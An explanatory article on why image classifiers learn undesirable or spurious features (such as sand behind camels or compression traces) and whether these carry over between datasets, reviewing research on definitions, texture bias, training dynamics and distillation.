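# Undesirable features in image classifiers and why they carry over between datasets

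## What is an undesirable feature?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "camel" or "cow". Most modern classifiers are neural networks. Training adjusts millions of numbers inside the network until its answers match the labels on a large collection of example photographs. The network can learn to use anything in the pictures that helps it match the labels, including things that have little to do with the task, such as the sand under a camel or a pattern of pixels too faint for a person to notice. Researchers call these undesirable features. A network that relies on them can score very well on pictures like those it was trained on, but fail on others, such as a photograph of a camel without sand.

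The carry-over of undesirable features between datasets is a nuisance, but two papers suggest it could also be useful in training. Lee, Park and colleagues (2021) reported in *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data* that image collections with nothing obvious in common share many undesirable features, so pictures of house numbers or cartoon characters can help train a better classifier of animals and vehicles. Park, Song and colleagues (2021) built a different training method on the same idea in *Task-Agnostic Undesirable Feature Deactivation Using Out-of-Distribution Data*. Both papers rely heavily on the term "undesirable", which is harder to define than it looks.

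### The parts of an image classifier

The network consists of a feature extractor, which is every layer except the last, and a linear last layer. The feature extractor takes in an image and outputs a list of numbers, often several hundred, which researchers call the penultimate activations. Each number is the value of one feature, where a feature is a function that turns an image into a number. One feature might have a high value for fur and another for a yellowish lower half of the picture, but most have no simple description. For each class, the last layer multiplies every activation by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant to get a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, and the network outputs the most probable class.

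Training changes the weights in both parts to lower the training loss, which measures the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the true labels over the training images. Because the loss depends only on the answers, a right answer lowers it by the same amount whether the reason behind it is good or bad.

The labelled images of the task are the target data, or in-distribution data. Two other kinds of image are common, and researchers often use the same name for both. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data are extra training images whose classes are not among the target classes, such as photographs of bedrooms for a network that sorts camels from cows. Lee and colleagues ignore any labels these images came with. Shifted test data show the target classes under changed conditions, such as a camel on a motorway, and are used only to test the trained network.

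Images can also change in ways no photographer would produce. An adversarial perturbation is a tiny alteration chosen to make the network err; a common limit lets each pixel move by at most 8/255 of its full range. Write L(x, y) for the loss on an image x with label y. Ordinary training lowers the average of L(x, y). Adversarial training lowers the average of

max over δ in S of L(x + δ, y),

where S is the set of permitted alterations δ, so the network trains on the worst version of each picture that the limit allows. The two procedures give very different networks. Lee and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. The ordinarily trained network had a clean accuracy (on unaltered test images) of 95.48% and a robust accuracy of 0.00% against PGD, an attack that searches step by step for the most harmful alteration. Adversarial training raised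 the robust accuracy to 49.92% and lowered the clean accuracy to 87.48%.

### A camel on the road

The standard example of an undesirable feature is the background of an image. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) contains an often-repeated thought experiment about a network that has to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so the network classifies the landscape instead of the animal. The rule "sand means camel, no sand means cow" can classify most of these images correctly.

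| Images | Sand | No sand | Rule is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: 500 camels | 470 | 30 | 94% |
| Training: 500 cows | 10 | 490 | 98% |
| Shifted test: 100 camels on roads | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Shifted test: 100 cows on roads | 0 | 100 | 100% |

The rule gets 960 of the 1,000 training images right, and it would do about as well on new photographs gathered in the same way. In the road photographs, it mistakes 90 of 100 camels for cows. It gets every cow right, though for the wrong reason, which brings its overall score there to 55%.

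Averages hide this sort of failure. In their survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) therefore divide the images into groups, one for each combination of class and background (or other suspect attribute), and look at the group with the highest loss. The equivalent measure for accuracy is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group. It reveals the sand rule's failure without any road photographs. The rule misclassifies all 30 camels without sand and all 10 cows with it, so its worst-group accuracy on the training set is zero, although its average accuracy is 96%.

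CounterAnimal is a collection of real photographs of 45 kinds of animal, some in their usual surroundings and some in unusual ones. *SwordBench* (2026) lists, for example, 125 ice bears on snow and 109 against greenery. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes a harsher use of the same photographs, in which the training pictures might show every ptarmigan on snow and every prairie chicken on grass, and the test pictures would show the reverse.

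### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offer definitions that make "the rule works" exact. They take two classes, write the label y as +1 or −1, and scale each feature f to have mean zero and variance one over the data. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over the data. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if it stays useful when an adversary alters the image:

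E[ inf over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.

Here Δ(x) is the set of permitted alterations, and "inf" selects the one that most reduces the feature's agreement with the label. A useful non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0, so the adversary can make it correlate negatively with the label.

In the camel example, the label is +1 for camel, and f is +1 for sand and −1 for no sand, which is close to the required scaling. The feature and label agree on 960 training images and disagree on 40, so the usefulness is (960 − 40)/1,000 = 0.92. On the road photographs, it is (110 − 90)/200 = 0.10, because usefulness depends on the set of images as well as the feature.

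Lee and colleagues borrow a toy model from Tsipras and colleagues (2018) that contains a very different kind of feature. In this model, an image contains many numbers, each equal to ε times the label y plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose there are 10,000 such numbers and ε is 0.03. Any single number is nearly worthless for predicting the label, but averaging them cancels most of the noise, and the sign of the average gives the right label about 99.9% of the time. After scaling, the average has a usefulness of about 0.95, slightly higher than that of sand. If an adversary shifts each number by 0.06 away from the label, which is tiny compared with the noise, each 0.03y becomes −0.03y and the usefulness falls to about −0.95.

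Sand is a robust feature in this technical sense, because no faint change to the pixels turns a photograph of a desert into one of a motorway, but it still fails on photographs taken on roads. A real network's detector of sand may be easier to fool than an ideal one. The averaged lean is non-robust, yet it works well on unaltered photographs from the same source. Resistance to tiny changes and reliability in new surroundings are separate properties, so a method that improves one may not improve the other.

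The definitions are a little looser than the intuition behind them. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that a feature could count as useful and non-robust just because it combines a useful robust feature with a useless non-robust one. They argue that their experiments rule this out, because networks trained on such combinations would not have classified new images correctly.

### Defining "undesirable" through unrelated images

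Usefulness does not settle which features are undesirable. Park and colleagues bring in the OOD data for that. Let F be the set of features that the extractor computes, Y the set of target labels, D the target data and D′ the OOD data. Their Definition 3.1 calls a feature f in F undesirable if

E over x′ in D′ [ max over y in Y of |Corr(f(x′), y)| ] ≥ ρ.

Corr is some measure of correlation, and ρ is now just a constant threshold, unrelated to the ρ of Ilyas and colleagues. Definition 3.2 calls f desirable if it is not undesirable and

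E over (x, y) in D [ |Corr(f(x), y)| ] ≥ ε,

with a threshold ε of its own. Park and colleagues explain the intuition as follows: an undesirable feature influences the network's decision even on images that are irrelevant to the task.

Taken literally, the formula in Definition 3.1 is undefined, because an image of a bedroom shows neither a camel nor a cow and so has no label y to correlate anything with. Trying each label in turn, as the maximum suggests, does not help, because y then stays constant while the images vary, and correlation with a constant is undefined. Averaging per-image correlations does not work either, because a correlation cannot be computed from a single image.

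The supplementary material to *Task-Agnostic Undesirable Feature Deactivation Using Out-of-Distribution Data* assumes that an out-of-distribution (OOD) image contains nothing that indicates a target label, and infers that everything the extractor outputs for such an image is undesirable. The argument therefore doesn't need correlation to identify undesirable features.

A better repair stays close to the stated intuition. Replace the missing label with the score s_y(x′) that the network gives to target class y, and take the correlation across the whole OOD set:

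max over y in Y of |Corr(f(x′), s_y(x′))| ≥ ρ.

Anyone with the network and the images can compute this. If bedrooms with beige carpets get higher camel scores than bedrooms with blue ones, the feature that responds to beige is undesirable. Lee and colleagues use a similar idea in their mathematical model, where each OOD image has an unobserved label q, the class its non-robust features point towards.

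Even under the repaired version, a feature with no weight in the last layer could pass the threshold because it rises and falls with one that does have weight. Ruling this out would require changing the feature's value and observing the score. A worse problem is that the test can flag the wrong feature. For example, a feature might respond both to long curved necks and to a certain type of desk lamp. If it raises the camel score in the bedroom pictures, it counts as undesirable, and Definition 3.2 then excludes it from the desirable features, although a curved neck is a rather good sign of a camel. Meanwhile, a feature for open desert may never respond to a bedroom, so the test would miss it. The result depends on which OOD images are used. Park and colleagues sensibly removed every class related to birds or vehicles from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, before using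 it as OOD data for tasks about birds and cars.

The formula matters little in practice, because neither training method evaluates it. OAT (Lee and colleagues) trains the network to give every class the same probability on OOD images, and TAUFE (Park and colleagues) pushes the penultimate activations for those images towards zero. Both act on whatever features the extractor picks up. To discuss their results, it is enough to define an undesirable feature more loosely, as one that influences the prediction but is not needed for the target task.

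### Four cases

That definition covers several different things. The sand is a *spurious* feature because it goes with the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. *Invariant Risk Minimization* calls a correlation spurious if there is no reason to expect it to hold in future as it did in the past. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) recall a pneumonia-detection network that learned to find a metal token technicians place on the patient during an X-ray. Different hospitals put the token in slightly different places, so its position helped to predict the disease. The opposite of a spurious feature is a core feature, which predicts the label under all the conditions of interest, as the shape of a camel does.

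A *non-robust* feature, like the averaged lean in the toy model, can be completely reliable on ordinary new photographs, but it fails under a deliberate attack.

Some undesirable features are *irrelevant to the label*. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) padded CIFAR-10 pictures with red pixels that had no correlation with the class. The network they trained on these pictures still learned features with visibly different colouring from those learned on the originals. Unlike in the camel example, the network had no correlation to exploit, so a better balanced set of photographs would not obviously fix the problem.

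The remaining case concerns features *invisible to people*. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, examined 47 visual encoders, which are general-purpose feature extractors. They trained a simple linear classifier on the encoders' features to predict how each picture had been taken or processed. With encoders trained on images and text together, the classifier identified the JPEG compression level, out of six, more than 80% of the time. Even with 95% of each picture covered, it identified the camera's manufacturer, out of nine, with over 20% accuracy for every encoder of this type, compared with 11% for guessing.

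Whether people can see a feature is separate from how it relates to the label, though, so this case overlaps with the others. Compression traces become spurious when one class tends to have stronger compression than another. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured the association between compression and class in ImageNet on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.047 for the version with 1,000 classes and 0.067 for a larger version. Both associations are weak, but the encoders trained on the larger version were consistently more sensitive to the traces.

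### Undesirable for which task?

If the task were to sort photographs by landscape, the sand would be a core feature and the camel a distraction. Whether camera and compression traces are undesirable also depends on the task. Stojnić and colleagues found that blurring, colour changes and conversion to grey during training made a network less sensitive to such traces, and its accuracy on sketches of the ImageNet classes rose from 26.4% to 30.0%. This suggests that the traces are undesirable for recognising objects. But when the task was to tell real photographs from computer-generated ones, networks that had learned to rely heavily on compression traces did better than a network trained on the original ImageNet.

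Bell and Wang give the example of an ImageNet picture of a man holding up a tench, a freshwater fish. Any feature of the man counts as spurious only because the label list includes "tench" but not "angler". Someone who wanted a description of the scene would consider the man half of it.

Researchers also disagree about what makes a feature undesirable. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers on spurious correlations and categorised their reasons for objecting to them, with some papers giving several. The most common reason, given in 126 papers, was that the correlation does not generalise to new data. Another 104 objected that the feature is irrelevant to the task, 80 that relying on it does harm, and 53 that a human would not use it. Only 12 used the statistician's criterion, the absence of a causal link. These standards can conflict. For example, a non-robust feature generalises to new photographs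 from the same source, but no human would use it. Anyone who claims that a method removes undesirable features therefore needs to state the standard and the task.

### Three meanings of "transfer"

The claim that undesirable features carry over between datasets can mean three things, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

A feature can carry over in the sense that two datasets both contain it. For example, beige surfaces occur in images of both deserts and bedrooms, and perhaps so do many patterns that people cannot see. This sense concerns the images and what a feature extractor computes from them.

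It can also mean that suppression carries over, so that a network that learns to ignore beige in bedrooms also ignores it behind camels. OAT and TAUFE rely on this. A shared feature is necessary for suppression to carry over but doesn't guarantee it. A deep network can make the effect of one feature depend on another, so it might learn to ignore beige only when there is a bed in the picture.

Finally, a network can inherit its reliance on a feature. Developers often fine-tune a network, which means taking one already trained on a large dataset and training it further on a smaller one. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) call it bias transfer when the old reliance persists after fine-tuning. In one example, the ImageNet class "tennis ball" makes networks trained on ImageNet sensitive to yellow circles. They fine-tuned such a network on CIFAR-10,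 which has no tennis balls, and pasted yellow circles onto the test pictures. The circles skewed the network's answers, but a network trained only on CIFAR-10 was not sensitive to them.

Bias transfer can occur even when the two datasets do not share the feature. If anything, it is more likely when the second dataset lacks the feature, because fine-tuning on images without yellow circles gives the network little opportunity to unlearn its response to them. The tennis-ball result is therefore not evidence that ImageNet and CIFAR-10 share that feature, or that suppressing a feature on one dataset would suppress it on the other.

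## Why do networks learn features that only happen to predict the label?

Training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, so a network will learn something about sand if most of the camels in the training photographs stand on it. But this doesn't explain why the network would depend on sand, because the camel's shape is in the same photographs and predicts the label better, since it also works for the 30 camels without sand.

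Which feature a network uses depends on how well each feature predicts the label, how easily the network can learn it, and how many training images have features that predict different labels.

### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is the probability that the feature points to the right class, which is 0.96 for sand in the camel example. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. Hermann and colleagues varied availability in two ways. Amplification multiplies the numbers that carry the feature, so that the feature makes up more of the input. Nesting first passes the feature through random nonlinear layers, which the network then has to undo.

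The experiments used artificial datasets of 3,200 training examples, each a list of 100 numbers. The core feature always had a predictivity of 0.9, and the spurious feature's predictivity was never higher. The statistically best classifier for such data may use both features, so the experiments measured how much more a trained network relied on the spurious feature than that classifier did. When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, networks relied on the spurious feature even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks showed a stronger bias, and linear ones showed very little.

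In images, a feature can be more available because it covers more pixels. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, on images of a coloured circle and a coloured square. The square's colour was the better clue to the class, but the network relied too much on the circle when the circle was larger. They found a similar effect with Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. As the background became more predictive in training, accuracy on birds whose background did not match their type fell much further than an optimal classifier's would have. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of background or removing the background's colour each reduced the problem.

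### An example with two features

A small calculation shows how availability affects the course of training. Take 1,000 images with labels y = +1 or −1. A core feature c equals y on every image. A spurious feature s equals y on 900 images and −y on the other 100, which are the conflicting images. The spurious feature is five times as amplified, so the network receives the numbers 5s and c and outputs the score

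f = w_s · 5s + w_c · c.

The sign of f is the predicted class. Both weights start at zero, and training lowers the average of ½(y − f)² by gradient descent with a learning rate (step size) of 0.02.

On the first step, the gradient is 5 × 0.8 = 4 for w_s and 1 for w_c, because s·y averages 0.8 and c·y averages 1. The weights rise to 0.08 and 0.02. Because w_s multiplies a number five times larger, the spurious feature now contributes 0.40 to the score and the core feature only 0.02. On a conflicting image the two contributions have opposite signs, so the network is right only if the core feature contributes more.

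| Training steps | Spurious contribution | Core contribution | Accuracy on 900 agreeing images | Accuracy on 100 conflicting images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 100% | 0% |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 100% | 0% |
| 40 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 100% | 0% |
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 100% | 100% |
| 500 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 100% | 100% |

For the first 80 steps, the network gets 90% of the images right and every conflicting image wrong. By step 10, the gradient on w_c has dropped from 1 to 0.32, even though the core feature contributes almost nothing yet. This happens because the spurious feature has already removed most of the error that the core feature would have removed, an effect researchers call gradient starvation.

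The core feature takes over at step 81 with 100 conflicting images and at step 422 with 20. With no conflicting images, both features fit the data perfectly and the core feature never takes over. Training then settles on contributions of 0.96 for the spurious feature and 0.04 for the core one. Collecting more photographs in the same way does not shorten the delay, because the proportion of conflicting images stays the same.

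Unlike this tiny network, large ones can also memorise individual images. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave the CIFAR-10 pictures random labels and found that standard networks could still fit the training set almost perfectly. A network with that much capacity can memorise the images that conflict with the spurious feature and still use that feature for the rest. More photographs might help, since the network would have more exceptions to memorise.

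### Which features are easy to learn?

Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, studied data in which a simple feature and several complex ones all predict the label. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many pieces a piecewise linear classifier needs to predict the label from that feature alone. The simplest features need only a single threshold, while those whose classes alternate across five or seven slabs are more complex. They scrambled features among the test examples to see which ones the networks relied on. Accuracy fell to chance when they scrambled the simple feature, but did not change when they scrambled all the complex ones. Adding more complex features to the data did not help.

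This is an extreme version of the example without conflicting images, where the core feature still had a contribution of 0.04. The evidence came from artificial or partly artificial data, such as handwritten digits joined to CIFAR-10 pictures, because the features in such data are clear. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later gave a general definition of a feature and established the bias for networks with one hidden layer. The bias can also do harm without any obvious spurious feature. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a network trained on balanced data can still perform worse on one group if that group's images are more complex for it.

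Simplicity is harder to define for photographs. In *High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Wang and colleagues used the Fourier transform to split images into a low-frequency part, which holds broad shapes and gradual shading, and a high-frequency part, which holds fine detail. They found that convolutional networks, the usual image classifiers at the time, also use the fine detail, and suggested this as one reason the networks' behaviour can seem strange to people.

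That need not conflict with another finding from the same period, that networks learn low frequencies first. As *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) explains, "frequency" has two meanings in this literature. It can describe how quickly brightness changes from pixel to pixel, or how quickly the network's output changes as its input changes. If every camel photograph contained a faint pattern of fine stripes, the stripes would be high-frequency in the first sense, but a rule that just measures their strength would be low-frequency in the second. A network could therefore learn that rule early. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) found that removing high frequencies makes networks' answers more like people's, which fits with Wang and colleagues' idea.

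### The case for texture bias, and against it

The best-known claim about which features networks learn easily concerns texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and colleagues (2018) used style transfer to make pictures with the shape of one class and the texture of another. The most famous shows a cat with the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and no kind of cat was among its top three answers. The same type of network learned to use shape when the researchers trained it on a version of ImageNet with altered textures.

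The cue-conflict benchmark became the standard test of whether a network classifies images by shape or by texture. Each image combines the shape of one class with the texture of another. The benchmark discards images that a network assigns to neither class and reports the share of the rest that the network classified by shape. That share is 96% for people and 20–30% for networks like ResNet-50.

Several recent papers argue that the benchmark exaggerates networks' bias towards texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that the texture fills the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. The transferred texture also brings colours and bits of outline with it. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes of the classes, which may have nudged them towards shape. *Visual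 Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of the background texture on 86 networks. Masking the texture outside the object raised shape-bias scores consistently and substantially, although the networks were unchanged.

Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed surfaces to suppress texture, and cut the image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the squares to suppress local shape.

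| Share of original accuracy kept | Texture suppressed | Local shape suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 62% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 93% | 65% |

A network that only recognised patches of texture should have performed well on the shuffled images, so the 28% is strong evidence against the simplest version of the texture claim. The 80% is weaker evidence because, by Burgert and colleagues' measure, this kind of smoothing removes only about half of the texture. Shuffling also adds artificial edges that could hurt performance by themselves. The results also depend on the type of image. Networks trained on aerial and satellite pictures relied much more on texture, and many of those trained on medical images relied heavily on colour.

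Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often could not identify the textures in the original benchmark. They built a new one from clearer shapes and textures, and ResNet-50's texture preference fell from 0.77 to 0.49, which is almost exactly neutral. The two scores measure slightly different things, though, because the new benchmark tests how well a network recognises each cue in a pure form, not which cue it follows when both are in the same picture. Adversarial training appeared to produce a strong preference for shape on the old benchmark but had no significant effect on the new one.

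Studies of newer systems have not settled whether networks prefer texture to shape. *BareBones* (2026) tested 26 vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, on images without any colour or surface detail, and their performance collapsed. This suggests that they need surface information, but a model could need texture without preferring it to shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that a training sequence modelled on the development of human eyesight makes networks rely on shape. However the preference should be measured, it seems to depend on training at least as much as on the design of the network. It is safer to say that ImageNet networks rely heavily on local detail than that they see texture instead of shape.

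### Learning speed and the neural tangent kernel

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) explains more generally why networks learn spurious features first. It uses the neural tangent kernel, which assigns each pair of images a number K(x, x′) measuring how much a small training step on x changes the network's output for x′. Each image has a list of derivatives of the output, one for each weight, and K(x, x′) is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two images' lists. K is probably large for two photographs of camels on sand, so training on one also changes the output for the other.

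The values for all pairs of training images form a table, or matrix. Its eigenvectors are patterns of scores across the images that training learns independently of one another, and each pattern has an eigenvalue λ that sets its speed. For a very wide network trained on the squared error, the remaining error in a pattern after time t is

e^(−ηλt) × the initial error,

where η is the learning rate. The two-feature network has eigenvalues of 25.65 and 0.35. The faster pattern is 4.94s + 0.16c, which is almost purely the spurious feature, and the network learns it 73 times as fast as the other.

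Lim and colleagues proved that in a linear network, patterns aligned with a large cluster of images have larger eigenvalues. If 95% of the waterbirds in a dataset are over water, those images form such a cluster. The researchers then looked at which pixels each pattern depends on in small nonlinear networks. On Waterbirds, the patterns learned fastest depended on the background. On a set of handwritten digits with a small patch in the corner, they depended on the patch.

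For ResNet-18, they defined availability as the alignment between a set of labels and the fastest patterns. On Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, "shortcut labels" had higher availability than the true labels. They had chosen the shortcut labels by hand to match the trained network's predictions, so the network would be expected to agree with those labels more often. The availability result is more informative because choosing the labels this way did not guarantee it.

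The speed difference alone would not matter if training went on long enough, as the two-feature example shows. Lim and colleagues argue that the network's reliance on the spurious feature can last when images in the same cluster vary. If we add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to both inputs in the example, the core feature alone gets 97.7% of images right, still well above the spurious feature's 90%. But training to the end leaves contributions of 0.32 for the spurious feature and 0.59 for the core one, and accuracy on conflicting images is only 82%. Overall accuracy is 98.1%, slightly better than with the core feature alone, so relying partly on the spurious feature is the best solution for those training data.

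This appears at first to conflict with Hermann and colleagues' result for linear networks. They proved that availability biases a ReLU network, the standard nonlinear kind, but not a linear one. Their proof assumes that the examples in each class vary very little, which Lim and colleagues consider unrealistic. The two groups also measure different things. Hermann and colleagues measure whether a network favours a feature for being more available, while Lim and colleagues measure how much influence the feature has at all. A linear network could therefore have no bias towards available features and still do badly on conflicting images.

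The theorem for ReLU networks implies that if the core feature has a predictivity of 0.9 and the spurious one 0.85, amplifying the spurious feature by a factor of 1.24 is enough to make the network more sensitive to it than to the core feature. However, this difference in sensitivity appears only in the ninth derivative of the quantity being analysed. The theorem gives the direction of the bias, but the experiments are much better evidence for its size.

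In 2023, Puli and colleagues instead attributed the problem to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. This loss keeps pushing the scores of different classes apart even after every answer is right, which can favour spurious features. Lim and colleagues showed that a strong penalty on large scores leads a linear network to the same decision boundary as the squared error. Spurious features influence that boundary too, so pushing scores apart cannot be the only cause.

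### When do networks abandon a spurious feature?

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, try to predict when a network will switch from a spurious feature to a core one. Their account depends on weight decay, a routine part of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Suppose that two solutions fit the training data perfectly, one with the spurious feature and large weights, the other with the core feature and smaller weights. A network that finds the spurious solution first has no more training error to reduce, but weight decay continues to shrink its weights and gradually moves it towards the other solution. If V_s and V_c are the sums of the squared weights in the two solutions, and d is the strength of the weight decay, the delay is proportional to

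(1/ηd) · log(V_s/V_c).

With η = 0.001, d = 0.1 and a tenfold ratio, that comes to about 23,000 steps, and doubling the weight decay would halve that number. The network should keep the spurious feature if the decay is very weak, and should fail to learn much at all if it is very strong.

To test this, Truong and Truong gave each CIFAR-10 class its own border colour, which matched the picture's class in 95% of the training pictures. They then tested the networks on pictures without borders.

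| Accuracy without borders | Weak decay | Intermediate decay | Strong decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 58–69% | 55–58% | 26–44% |
| ResNet-18, no normalisation | 60.0% | 69.8% | 49.5% |
| ResNet-18, batch normalisation | 73.9% | 78.1% | 74.7% |

The ResNet-18 results peak at intermediate weight decay, as predicted. But the small network, which Truong and Truong used for most of their experiments, did best with weak decay, when the account predicts that it should have kept relying on the borders. The formula for the delay also failed on CIFAR-10. In a third version of ResNet-18, with another kind of normalisation, the weights shrank as much as in the batch-normalised version, but the network reached only 50.5%, so smaller weights do not guarantee a switch. On Waterbirds, no amount of weight decay helped with the conflicting images.

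Truong and Truong also make two theoretical claims that can't both be true of the same pair of solutions. They assume that the spurious solution has larger weights than the core one, but they say its weights are smaller when explaining why networks reach it first. Their clearest result does not depend on these claims. As the border colour went from 50% reliable to 100%, the small network's accuracy on images without borders fell from 78.2% to 10.2%, which is what guessing would achieve. The same happens in the two-feature example when no conflicting images remain.

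### The effect of large learning rates

The learning rate also affects how much a network relies on spurious features. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained networks on datasets with known spurious features, such as digits whose colour matched their class in 97.5% of the training images. They then tested the networks on images where colour and digit were unrelated. Higher learning rates gave higher accuracy, up to the point where training became unstable. On the coloured digits, the choice of learning rate changed accuracy by about 4 percentage points for a simple network, 23 for ResNet-18 and 31 for ResNet-50.

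In most of these experiments, training continued until the network classified every training image correctly. So the networks with low learning rates also learned the conflicting images, apparently by memorising them.

Barsbey and colleagues think that confident mistakes explain the difference. A large learning rate makes the weights and the scores grow quickly while the network still relies on the spurious feature. In the earlier example of 900 agreeing and 100 conflicting images, if the network gives every image a score of size 1 in favour of the class that the spurious feature indicates, the conflicting images account for 32% of the cross-entropy loss. If the scores grow to 5, the share rises to 99%. Almost all of the change in the weights then comes from images on which the spurious feature is wrong. In their experiments, the largest share of the loss that conflicting images reached during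 training correlated very strongly with accuracy on the test images. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it doesn't prove that the learning rate works only in this way.

The simple kernel account cannot explain this effect. In its formula, the learning rate appears only multiplied by time, so a higher rate produces the same result sooner. The effect requires the cross-entropy loss, large discrete steps, or both.

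It also fits poorly with the norm-hierarchy account, in which shrinking weights make the network rely less on the spurious feature, because here growing weights have that effect. Perhaps growth helps early in training and shrinkage helps later, but neither paper tests that. Truong and Truong's small network did best when its weights grew largest, which fits Barsbey and colleagues' explanation better than the Truongs' own.

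### Where in the network does the reliance form?

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) divided networks into six blocks of layers and trained some blocks on data with a spurious feature and the others on data without one. In one experiment, they blended a clearly visible handwritten digit into the corner of each CIFAR-10 picture. The digit was random in the clean data and almost always matched the class in the skewed data. The results for ResNet-18 are roughly as follows.

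| Feature extractor learned from | Last layer learned from | Error on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | Clean data | 4.3% |
| Clean data | Skewed data | about 4% |
| Skewed data | Clean data | about 9% |
| Skewed data | Skewed data | 25.3% |

A last layer trained on skewed data did practically no harm if the feature extractor was trained on clean data. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that the extractor has to encode the spurious feature strongly before the last layer will rely on it. Combining an extractor trained on skewed data with a last layer trained on clean data removed about three quarters of the damage. The extractor must still have been computing useful core features, and the last layer trained on skewed data had given them too little weight. Across all their datasets and architectures, the last layer accounted for 67–88% of this "forgetting" of core features.

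They summarise the pattern as shallow layers encoding the spurious feature and deep layers forgetting the core one, though the "shallow" layers were sometimes past the middle of the network. The first layer contributed little in any of the fine-tuned networks. For ResNet-18, the fourth of the six blocks contributed the largest share of the encoding of the corner digit, about 46%. On CelebA, where the spurious correlation was between gender and hair colour, most of the encoding was in the fifth block. A small vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, encoded the corner digit mainly in the second and third blocks.

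Gradient starvation would explain why so much of the forgetting happens in the last layer. Once the network has used the digit in the corner to remove most of the training error, little gradient remains to raise the last layer's weights on the core features, even if the extractor computes them well. Retraining the last layer takes much less computation than retraining the whole network, but it requires images in which the spurious feature does not predict the label. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiment, it still left the error at about twice the clean level.

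## Why do networks also learn features that do not predict the label?

Zhang and colleagues argue that a network trained on images of camels and cows could learn sand as a feature even if both animals appeared with equal amounts of sand. They call this feature contamination, in which a network learns background features unrelated to the label while it learns core features.

### Copying a robust network

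Their starting point was an experiment with CLIP, a family of networks that OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web. CLIP networks cope unusually well with shifted test data. Zhang and colleagues used them as teachers. Each student had the same design as its teacher but random starting weights. It learned to reproduce the teacher's final activations, the list of numbers that a CLIP network outputs for an image, on the ImageNet training photographs, a process known as distillation. The researchers then added a linear classification layer to each network, trained that layer on the ImageNet labels, and tested both networks. These are the results for the smallest pair, with a ResNet-50 design:

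| Test images | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 69.9% |
| ImageNetV2 (new photographs, gathered in a similar way) | 59.0% | 58.0% |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions and places) | 37.7% | 32.7% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen for being difficult) | 17.3% | 8.3% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions) | 51.2% | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 31.9% | 21.0% |

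All four ResNet students came within 0.6 percentage points of their teachers' accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, but scored 8 to 12 points lower on average on the shifted sets. Copying did help, as the students closed about half of the robustness gap compared with ordinary networks of similar ImageNet accuracy.

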